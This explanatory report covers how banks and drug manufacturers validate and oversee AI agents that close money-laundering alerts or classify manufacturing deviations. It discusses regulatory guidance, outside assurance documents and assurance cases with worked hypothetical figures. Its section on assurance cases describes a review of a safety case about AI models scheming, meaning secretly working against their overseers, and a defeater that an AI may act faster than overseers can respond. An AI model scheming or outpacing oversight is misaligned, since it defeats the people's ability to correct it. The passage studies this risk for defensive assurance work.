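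Ongoing monitoring checks for changes in products, clients or data that could make a model perform worse. It is easy to apply to AI agents, but it has to happen more often because the supplier may change the agent's model between annual reviews.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. It suits a loan model because borrowers either repay or default, although the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Many more outcomes are missing for alerts. The bank knows that investigators agreed with 70% of the agent's escalations, but it has no such result for the 19,000 alerts that the agent closed. The bank can't tell from its ordinary records whether 1% of those were suspicious, in which case the agent found 79% of the suspicious alerts, or 5%, in which case it found only 42%.

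Under the guidance, validation also depends on "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing to get things changed. This principle suits agents at least as well as it suits models. A manager who has promised to halve the cost of alert review shouldn't decide whether the agent's closures were right. The 2026 version allows more flexibility about where the challengers sit in the organisation, and makes rigour the test of a validation. That helps small compliance departments, but it also makes it easier for a bank to present a sympathetic colleague as independent.

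### Why wrongly closed alerts stay hidden

A money launderer has no reason to complain when the agent closes an alert about them, and an honest customer usually doesn't know there was an alert. Victims of the underlying crime rarely know which banks the money passed through. The police rarely tell a bank what came of the reports it filed, and they can't give feedback on reports it never filed.

An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. At Bank of America, the system automatically released later payments that matched an alert an analyst had cleared. An agent could carry a mistake forward less visibly if it reads "reviewed in March, no concern" in the customer's file and then checks the next alert less carefully.

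To find wrongly closed alerts, a bank has to reopen some of them. A quality-assurance team draws a random sample of closed alerts, and an experienced investigator decides each one again from the account records, without reading the agent's explanation. The investigator judges whether the bank should have escalated the alert given what it knew at the time, not whether the customer was laundering money, which the bank may never be able to establish.

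If the team reopens 300 of the 19,000 closed alerts and finds three that the agent should have escalated, the best estimate is 190 wrongly closed alerts a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40 to 550. This means the agent may have found anywhere from 56% to 95% of the suspicious alerts.

Random sampling spends most of the team's time on harmless alerts, so banks can add searches where mistakes are more likely:

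- When the bank reports a customer, someone rereads every alert the agent closed on that customer in the previous year.
- When the police ask for a customer's records, or a newspaper reports an arrest, the team does the same.
- When the team finds one wrongly closed alert, it looks for others with the same pattern, since the agent probably treated them alike.

These searches find real mistakes with little effort, but they can't replace the random sample, because they cover only customers who eventually attracted attention. Rereading closed alerts also can't reveal suspicious payments that never raised an alert. To find those, the bank has to sample payments that fell just short of the software's thresholds.

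The correction often comes late. A bank can still report a customer eight months after it should have, but by then the money has usually been moved elsewhere.

### The revision of April 2026

The agencies issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026, as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew the 2011 guidance, a booklet in its examiners' handbook, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on models that support compliance with money-laundering rules. The 2021 statement was the only document on model risk that dealt with how banks review money-laundering alerts.

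The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The guidance is not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell interprets this to mean that such tools remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general.

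The guidance's definition of a model covers complex quantitative methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, and excludes simple rule-based software. If a bank uses a statistical model to raise alerts, that model falls under the guidance, but the agent that then decides which alerts nobody will investigate does not. The bank could validate the statistical model thoroughly, hardly test the agent, and still be following the guidance.

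In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. The FDIC issued a narrower request, asking how examiners of banks' IT can tell unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

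### Room to experiment, or a gap

Bankers mostly welcomed the revision. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, said the old guidance predated generative AI and that applying it to AI had created uncertainty and held back innovation (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The American Banker commentary *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, and that governance is necessary despite the exclusion. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, likewise leaves it to each bank's management to decide when and how to innovate (quoted in FindKnowDo's *Two Fed Views on AI*).

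American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to sort out many of the problems of agentic AI themselves. To check the alert agent, one bank might reopen 300 closed alerts a month and another 20 a year, and neither could point to a standard for how many are enough.

The exclusion changes less in law than either side suggests, because the guidance doesn't bind banks even for the models it covers. But banks lack a shared idea of good practice, which is a bigger problem for small banks than for large ones. A large bank already employs validators who can adapt their methods. Moody's, which sells risk software, ran a survey with Risk.net and reports in *One inventory, one lifecycle* that many leading institutions were extending their existing model risk management to AI. A small bank that rents an alert agent may have no validators,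 and so may gain little from the freedom to design its own tests.

Anti-money-laundering law also applies whether or not an agent counts as a model. The Federal Reserve's July 2026 proposal would keep independent testing as a core part of anti-money-laundering programmes at the banks it supervises (National Law Review, *Federal Reserve Proposes Risk-Based AML/CFT Program Requirements*, 2026). Once a bank has properly set up its programme, the Federal Reserve would generally take enforcement action only for significant or systemic failures. An analyst wrongly closing one case would rarely meet that threshold, but an agent that misreads the same pattern 200 times might well do so, which gives banks a strong reason to look for repeated errors.

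### What US examiners now ask about agents

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. By June 2026, they were using routine examinations to ask how banks used AI in lending, customer checks and sanctions screening, and whether they had "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that watchdogs were asking about the limits on agents, who approves their actions, and whether the bank can trace and audit their decisions.

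On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which covers generative and agentic AI. It is the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). It creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably do so anyway, because it shows what an examiner may ask.

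The OCC's framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure. In an example from the OCC (2026), a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for sorting uses into four tiers: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and where the system came from. The list omits how likely somebody is to notice a mistake, although missed mistakes are the main weakness of alert review. The framework covers the detection of failures under resilience instead.

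The OCC suggests defining an agent's purpose with limits that a bank can test. "Reviews alerts" is too vague. A tester can try to make the agent break a more specific limit, such as "may close alerts on personal accounts with no foreign payments, and must escalate if the customer's file is out of date". Mayer Brown notes that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. So if this agent correctly closed an alert on a company account, the bank would still have to find out why it was able to.

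According to the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if it can answer the same prompt differently or if its supplier changes it. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions possible tests such as deliberately attacking the system and using one language model to judge another. An AI judge could reread all 19,000 closed alerts, but it may miss the same things the agent missed, so the bank still needs the investigator's sample.

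The framework distinguishes a person who approves each action in advance from one who monitors the agent and can step in. Both need the expertise, information, authority and time to intervene. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports the OCC's warning that clicking a button is not necessarily meaningful oversight. One person approving all 19,000 closures would have to approve about 76 every working day, which would take 25 hours at 20 minutes each. The bank would have to hire several more reviewers, accept that most approvals were nominal, or let the agent close low-risk alerts by itself and use the reviewers' time for sampling.

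Records should allow the bank to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. For a closed alert, that means keeping both the account data the agent read and its explanation for closing the alert, because the customer's file will have changed by the time someone reviews the decision.

Greenberg Traurig points out that a bank's responsibility for an agent it buys extends to AI hidden inside another product, even though the bank may have no contract with the company that runs the model. The bank therefore needs its vendor to pass on notice of model changes, and should reopen a new sample of closed alerts after each change.

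### Britain, Canada and the securities industry

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, applies model risk management to some software that the US agencies excluded. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 covers decision-support tools and AI components built into a workflow, according to Moody's. A British bank would therefore have good reason to list the alert agent among its models and have it independently validated. More recently, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank have pressed banks to improve their recovery plans, Khaleej Times reports. For alert review, such a plan has to include enough trained analysts to take over if the bank suspends the agent, because new alerts keep arriving.

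Canada's approach is similar to Britain's. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) finalised its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline expressly includes AI and also covers models that a bank buys from a supplier. Under it, a bank can't exempt an AI agent from model risk management merely because the agent is new or comes from a supplier.

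The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, works from its existing rules, as the OCC does. Its 2026 oversight report warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or take so many steps that nobody can trace a result. FINRA suggests that firms decide where a person must be involved, restrict what agents can do and track their actions. For generative AI in general, it also suggests keeping prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. With that record, a broker that discovers a money-laundering alert was wrongly closed can find every other alert that the same version closed.

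None of these authorities sets a maximum share of alerts that can be wrongly closed, so a bank or broker has to choose its own limit. It should do this before seeing results from the first sample.

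## Certificates, outside assurance reports and assurance cases

A vendor that sells an agent to a drug manufacturer often provides outside assurance, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or the results of an independent evaluation. Even if all three are sound, the agent can still miss critical deviations at the plant that bought it.

### What the outside documents cover

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that such standards deal mainly with an organisation's practices and processes, whereas laws such as the EU AI Act deal with individual AI systems. According to the certification body DQS, an accredited certifier audits the management system in two stages, issues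 a certificate if it conforms, and then returns for periodic surveillance. Certifiers must themselves meet ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), which is meant to show that they are competent and consistent.

The certificate does not require an agent to meet a minimum level of accuracy. If the vendor finds that its agent misses 5% of critical deviations, records the risk, assigns someone to manage it and plans an improvement, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the management system is working well. The buyer learns that the vendor has a process for handling such problems, and can ask to see the record of this one.

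A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a supplier's controls for up to five criteria, which KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* lists as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the controls at a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant tests whether they worked over a period, typically six to 18 months, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of confirming that a supplier withdrew one former employee's access. That is enough for Type 1, but Type 2 would need a sample of leavers from the whole period. Financial auditors make the same distinction about a client's controls.

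Processing integrity covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time, so it seems the criterion closest to what a quality unit wants to know. The accountant tests the supplier's controls, such as a check that every deviation report sent in gets an answer, but doesn't normally classify the reports again to see whether the answers were right. The supplier may have left this criterion out, because only security is compulsory, and the assurance report may exclude the company that runs the underlying language model. The buyer should also look for the list of controls that customers have to operate themselves. If it includes "the customer reviews all output", the supplier's clean report depends on that review working, which nobody has measured.

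An independent technical evaluation gives more direct evidence of the agent's behaviour, because somebody outside the vendor tests a particular version. Suppose a laboratory tested version 4.1 on 500 invented deviation reports in June and found it right on 98%. In November the plant runs version 4.2, adds its own procedures to the agent's instructions, and gives it reports written in operators' shorthand. The laboratory can't have tested that combination, or how the plant's reviewers work with the agent. The buyer should also ask who chose the tests and whether the vendor could have withheld a bad result.

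| Document | What somebody outside examined | When | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's AI management system | At the audit and at later surveillance visits | How often any particular agent is wrong |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The design of a supplier's controls | On one date | Whether the controls kept working |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The operation of those controls | Over a past period | Whether the agent's judgements are right |
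| Technical evaluation | One version of a system, on chosen tests | At the time of testing | How it performs on the buyer's cases, with the buyer's checks |

These documents can still save the buyer work. A Type 2 report is decent evidence that the vendor restricts access to customers' data, which a plant would find hard to test itself. Poor evaluation results are a good reason to reject an agent early.

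### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the laws in Annex I and needs an outside conformity assessment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) names recruitment, credit assessment, education and pricing of life and health insurance among the Annex III areas, and medical devices, toys and lifts among the Annex I products.

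*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Legal 500 points out that the new dates don't depend on whether technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan on another delay.

Some duties belong to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 17 requires a documented quality management system covering design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The 2026 amendment lets small providers run this quality management system on a smaller scale, as long as it is no less rigorous.

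The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has other duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives them in full. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

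These duties are sensible, but Article 26 doesn't require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors a human reviewer catches. A deployer could meet the oversight duty with a trained reviewer who has full authority to overrule the system but catches only a fifth of its errors.

Most of the quality and compliance work discussed so far appears to fall outside the high-risk class. Annex III covers neither classifying deviations at a drug plant nor an auditor's tool for choosing contracts, and Annex I doesn't cover medicines. For products that Annex I does cover, the 2026 amendment excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

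According to the law firm William Fry, a bank's agent for closing money-laundering alerts will ordinarily be outside too, unless the bank also intends to use it to assess creditworthiness. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) notes that the Act's exception for fraud detection doesn't cover money laundering, so the exception wouldn't help in that case.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Under the FDA's draft framework, by contrast, evidence from sources other than the model can lower the model risk. The Act does exempt some listed uses in which the AI plays a minor part, such as narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work and improving work a person has finished. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification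 of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) includes an exempt tool that flags a teacher's unusual grades for a human assessor to investigate. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

A plant could also make its deviation agent high-risk without noticing, for example if managers start using it to rank operators by the mistakes in their reports and base promotions on the ranking. Annex III lists evaluating workers as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, warn that a deployer who changes a system's purpose in this way may take on the provider's duties.

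Systems already in use before the new dates come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems that public authorities use, which have until August 2030 to comply. An existing agent whose vendor replaces the model twice a year could come under the duties if a new model counts as a significant change.

### Government standards for agents

Australia has gone further than most governments in writing requirements specifically for agents. Its standard applies to government agencies, so a drug manufacturer can use it only as a guide. Statement AGT.6 requires agencies to evaluate agents continuously. They must test an agent against unexpected inputs, measure how often it completes its tasks, confirm that it stays within its permissions, and periodically revalidate it. They must also evaluate how it works with its tools, surroundings and memory.

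These tests would show whether the deviation agent opens the pressure log for the right room, asks for the right dates and retrieves past classifications correctly. A score for final answers could miss errors in all of these steps, because an agent can read the wrong log and still correctly answer "minor". The statement sets no pass marks and doesn't include measuring how many errors the human overseers catch. It includes letting the agent evaluate its own output, which is a weak check because a model may well repeat its own mistake.

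The United States has a programme on AI agents but no comparable standard. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the programme's aim as making agents secure, trusted and able to work together. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also planned to hear from the financial, health care and education sectors, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. Organisations can contribute to this work but can't yet cite it as a standard their agents have met.

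### How an assurance case works

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For example, if a test report shows that an agent classified 300 critical deviations correctly, the assurance case has to explain why this result justifies letting the agent's answers take effect at a particular plant, and what could make that reasoning fail.

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) defines defeaters as arguments or evidence that undermine the claims in a safety case. A defeater can contradict a claim directly, as when an inspector finds a contaminated batch that the agent had classed as a minor deviation. It can cast doubt on the evidence, for instance by showing that the experts who wrote the answer key were wrong. It can also break the link between the evidence and the claim, for example if the test results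 are accurate but the plant has since installed a new filling machine.

Assurance cases come from safety engineering, where they are called safety cases. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore installation in British waters submit a safety case to the regulator. The nuclear, rail and defence industries use them too. Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

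Developers and researchers have recently begun to write safety cases for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that these cases need continual updating, because engineers discover much of an AI system's behaviour by observing it, whereas they can specify a conventional system's behaviour in advance.

Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its models were not capable enough at scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge of them, to cause serious harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of it. DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters are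 unmitigated. They also found no analysis of how critical each claim was or how much confidence it needed.

A later example, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), gives each defeater a status and a severity. One high-severity defeater, that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, is marked "Acknowledged, unresolved". Before anyone relies on the system, someone with authority should either confirm that the doubt has been resolved or accept the remaining risk in writing, even though an unresolved defeater doesn't prove that the case will fail.

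### Whether assurance cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

The loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, supports her. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was safe anyway. A quality unit could easily make the same mistake with an agent that has worked for a year without a complaint.

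The usual reply is that defeaters build Leveson's advice into the method, since the team has to search for reasons its own argument might fail. This helps only if the search is serious. A team that wants its agent approved can list many defeaters that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to characterise and manage defeaters, but a tidy record can still omit important ones. Language models can suggest more defeaters, though in a 2024 study by Viger and colleagues, two safety experts who reviewed such suggestions agreed very little about their quality.

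As a better safeguard, the reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that an outside reviewer decide which parts of the case are weakest, and how much risk remains, before reading the developer's own assessment. This protects her judgement in the same way as classifying a deviation before seeing the agent's answer. Some confirmation bias remains, because she still depends on evidence that the developer chose to collect. But a manager who approves an agent because of a few good test results is at least as exposed to this bias, and leaves no written argument for others to challenge.

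### A worked case for the deviation agent

All the figures in this example are hypothetical. The quality unit wants to make the following claim:

*When version 4.2 of the agent classes a deviation from packaging or the warehouse as minor, the classification may take effect at once, provided that a person reviews a random one in five within a week.*

A person still classifies every report from the rest of the plant, including the sterile filling area, and decides every case that the agent calls major or critical. The plant's equipment register determines each report's area, so a report can't get less checking because the agent misread its location.

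Packaging and the warehouse produce 1,000 of the plant's 2,000 deviation reports a year, including eight of its 40 critical ones. The agent classes about 850 of the 1,000 as minor. Before testing, the unit sets two limits. Testing must show with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than 1% of critical deviations, and no more than 20 major deviations a year may still be classed as minor when the batch leaves. An expert who re-examined a sample of old files estimated that the staff let through roughly 20 a year themselves.

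| Evidence | Hypothetical result | Defeater | Answer, and the doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative test | 600 random reports from last year: 18 wrong, including six major deviations classed as minor | Next year's reports may be different | A person classifies the first 100 reports involving any new product, machine or form. Gradual changes in how operators write could still go unnoticed. |
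| Missed critical cases | 300 archived critical reports from packaging and warehouses at eight plants: none missed | The archive includes only critical deviations that somebody recognised | An expert reread 200 old "minor" files with the original logs and found none that were critical. That still allows for up to about 13 a year. |
| Reviewers' detection rate | 60 planted errors, all major deviations classed as minor: reviewers caught 51 | Reviewers may have checked harder because they expected a test | The unit keeps planting one error a month. This is too few to reveal a slow decline within a year. |
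| Parallel running | 500 live reports over six months: 16 wrong, and all four critical ones recognised | Staff and agent may make the same mistakes | An expert redid 100 reports on which they agreed and found no errors. Up to 3% of such reports could still be wrong. |
| Reversal | 20 rehearsals: staff reopened the file and blocked the batch in time in all of them | An urgent batch may leave before the weekly review | The warehouse software blocks shipment until the review is finished. Staff could still fail to act on up to about 14% of the errors they find. |
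| Change control | The vendor announced both of this year's updates 30 days ahead, and the unit repeated its tests | The vendor, or its model supplier, may change something without notice | The unit reruns 50 fixed reports every month. A change that affects only unusual reports may not show up. |

The second row raises the most serious doubt, because the old minor files may include critical deviations that nobody recognised. The unit can still decide to go ahead, because staff were already missing any such deviations before it started using the agent. It should record that reason and keep looking for the deviations.

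The evidence also has to show that the limit of 20 major deviations is met. In the representative test, six out of 600 were major deviations that the agent classed as minor, which suggests about ten such errors a year. Reviewers read a fifth of the minor classifications and catch 85% of the errors they read, or 17% of all such errors. About eight a year would therefore escape. Chance could have made each of these results look too good. If the true figures were at the unfavourable ends of their 95% confidence ranges, the agent would make about 22 such errors a year, reviewers would catch 74% of those they read, and staff would correct 86% of the caught errors in time. About 19 errors a year would then escape, just inside the limit.

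So the case depends much more on the agent's accuracy than on the review. The sample is mainly used to detect whether the agent performs worse in live work than it did in the tests.

Before the head of quality signs, someone from another plant reads the evidence and lists its weakest points without seeing the unit's defeaters. She might notice that only 40 of the 300 critical reports came from this plant, and that those 40 alone rule out only miss rates above about 7%. The unit would then have to show that the other plants' equipment and report forms are similar enough for their reports to count.

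### When the plant would withdraw reliance

The file also has to include the conditions that would end the arrangement. If anyone finds a critical deviation that the agent classed as minor, a person classifies every new report from that day on, and an expert rereads the year's minor files from the same area. If the monthly rerun produces different answers that nobody can explain, the agent goes back to parallel running. If reviewers miss three planted errors in a row, which should happen by chance in only about one in 300 sets of three, a person reads every report until the unit finds out why.

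The error rate also needs a threshold. If the agent misfiles ten major deviations a year, as the test suggested, reviewers should find one or two of them in their sample, so the unit could return to full review whenever they find four within twelve months. But this threshold could easily miss a higher error rate. If the agent misfiled 20 a year, reviewers would reach four in fewer than half of all years. At 40 a year, twice the limit, they would reach it in about nine years out of ten. To get an earlier warning, the plant would have to read more than one report in five, which would reduce the time the agent saves.

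### Why the same file would not cover critical cases

The file provides very little support for letting the agent close critical cases alone, even though the agent has recognised 300 critical deviations in a row. To close a case, it would also have to find the root cause, choose corrective action and decide what happens to the batch, and the unit has tested none of this. An agent could, for example, correctly label contamination "critical" but wrongly attribute it to a faulty sensor.

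Another weakness is that the evidence comes from packaging and the warehouse, while 32 of the plant's 40 critical deviations a year happen elsewhere. Many of those are in the sterile filling area, which the file excludes. Parallel running included only four critical reports.

The evidence from the rehearsals doesn't apply to critical cases either, because the rehearsals covered batches still on site, where a person could block the shipment. If the agent closes a critical case and releases the batch, there may be nobody who can stop the shipment, and the WHO defines a critical deviation as one where harm is highly probable. Even if the unit could show that the agent wrongly closes fewer than 1% of critical cases, there could still be one wrong closure every two and a half years.

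There are also legal obstacles. Investigators are not allowed to approve their own remedies, and Europe's draft Annex 22 would ban language models in critical applications.

A file for critical cases would therefore need a new claim and new tests, in which experts judge whole investigations against the original records. The plant would need years to collect enough new cases, and an expert may need days to judge each investigation. In the meantime, the agent could draft these investigations for a person who also works from the original records. This would save some time and start to build the missing evidence.
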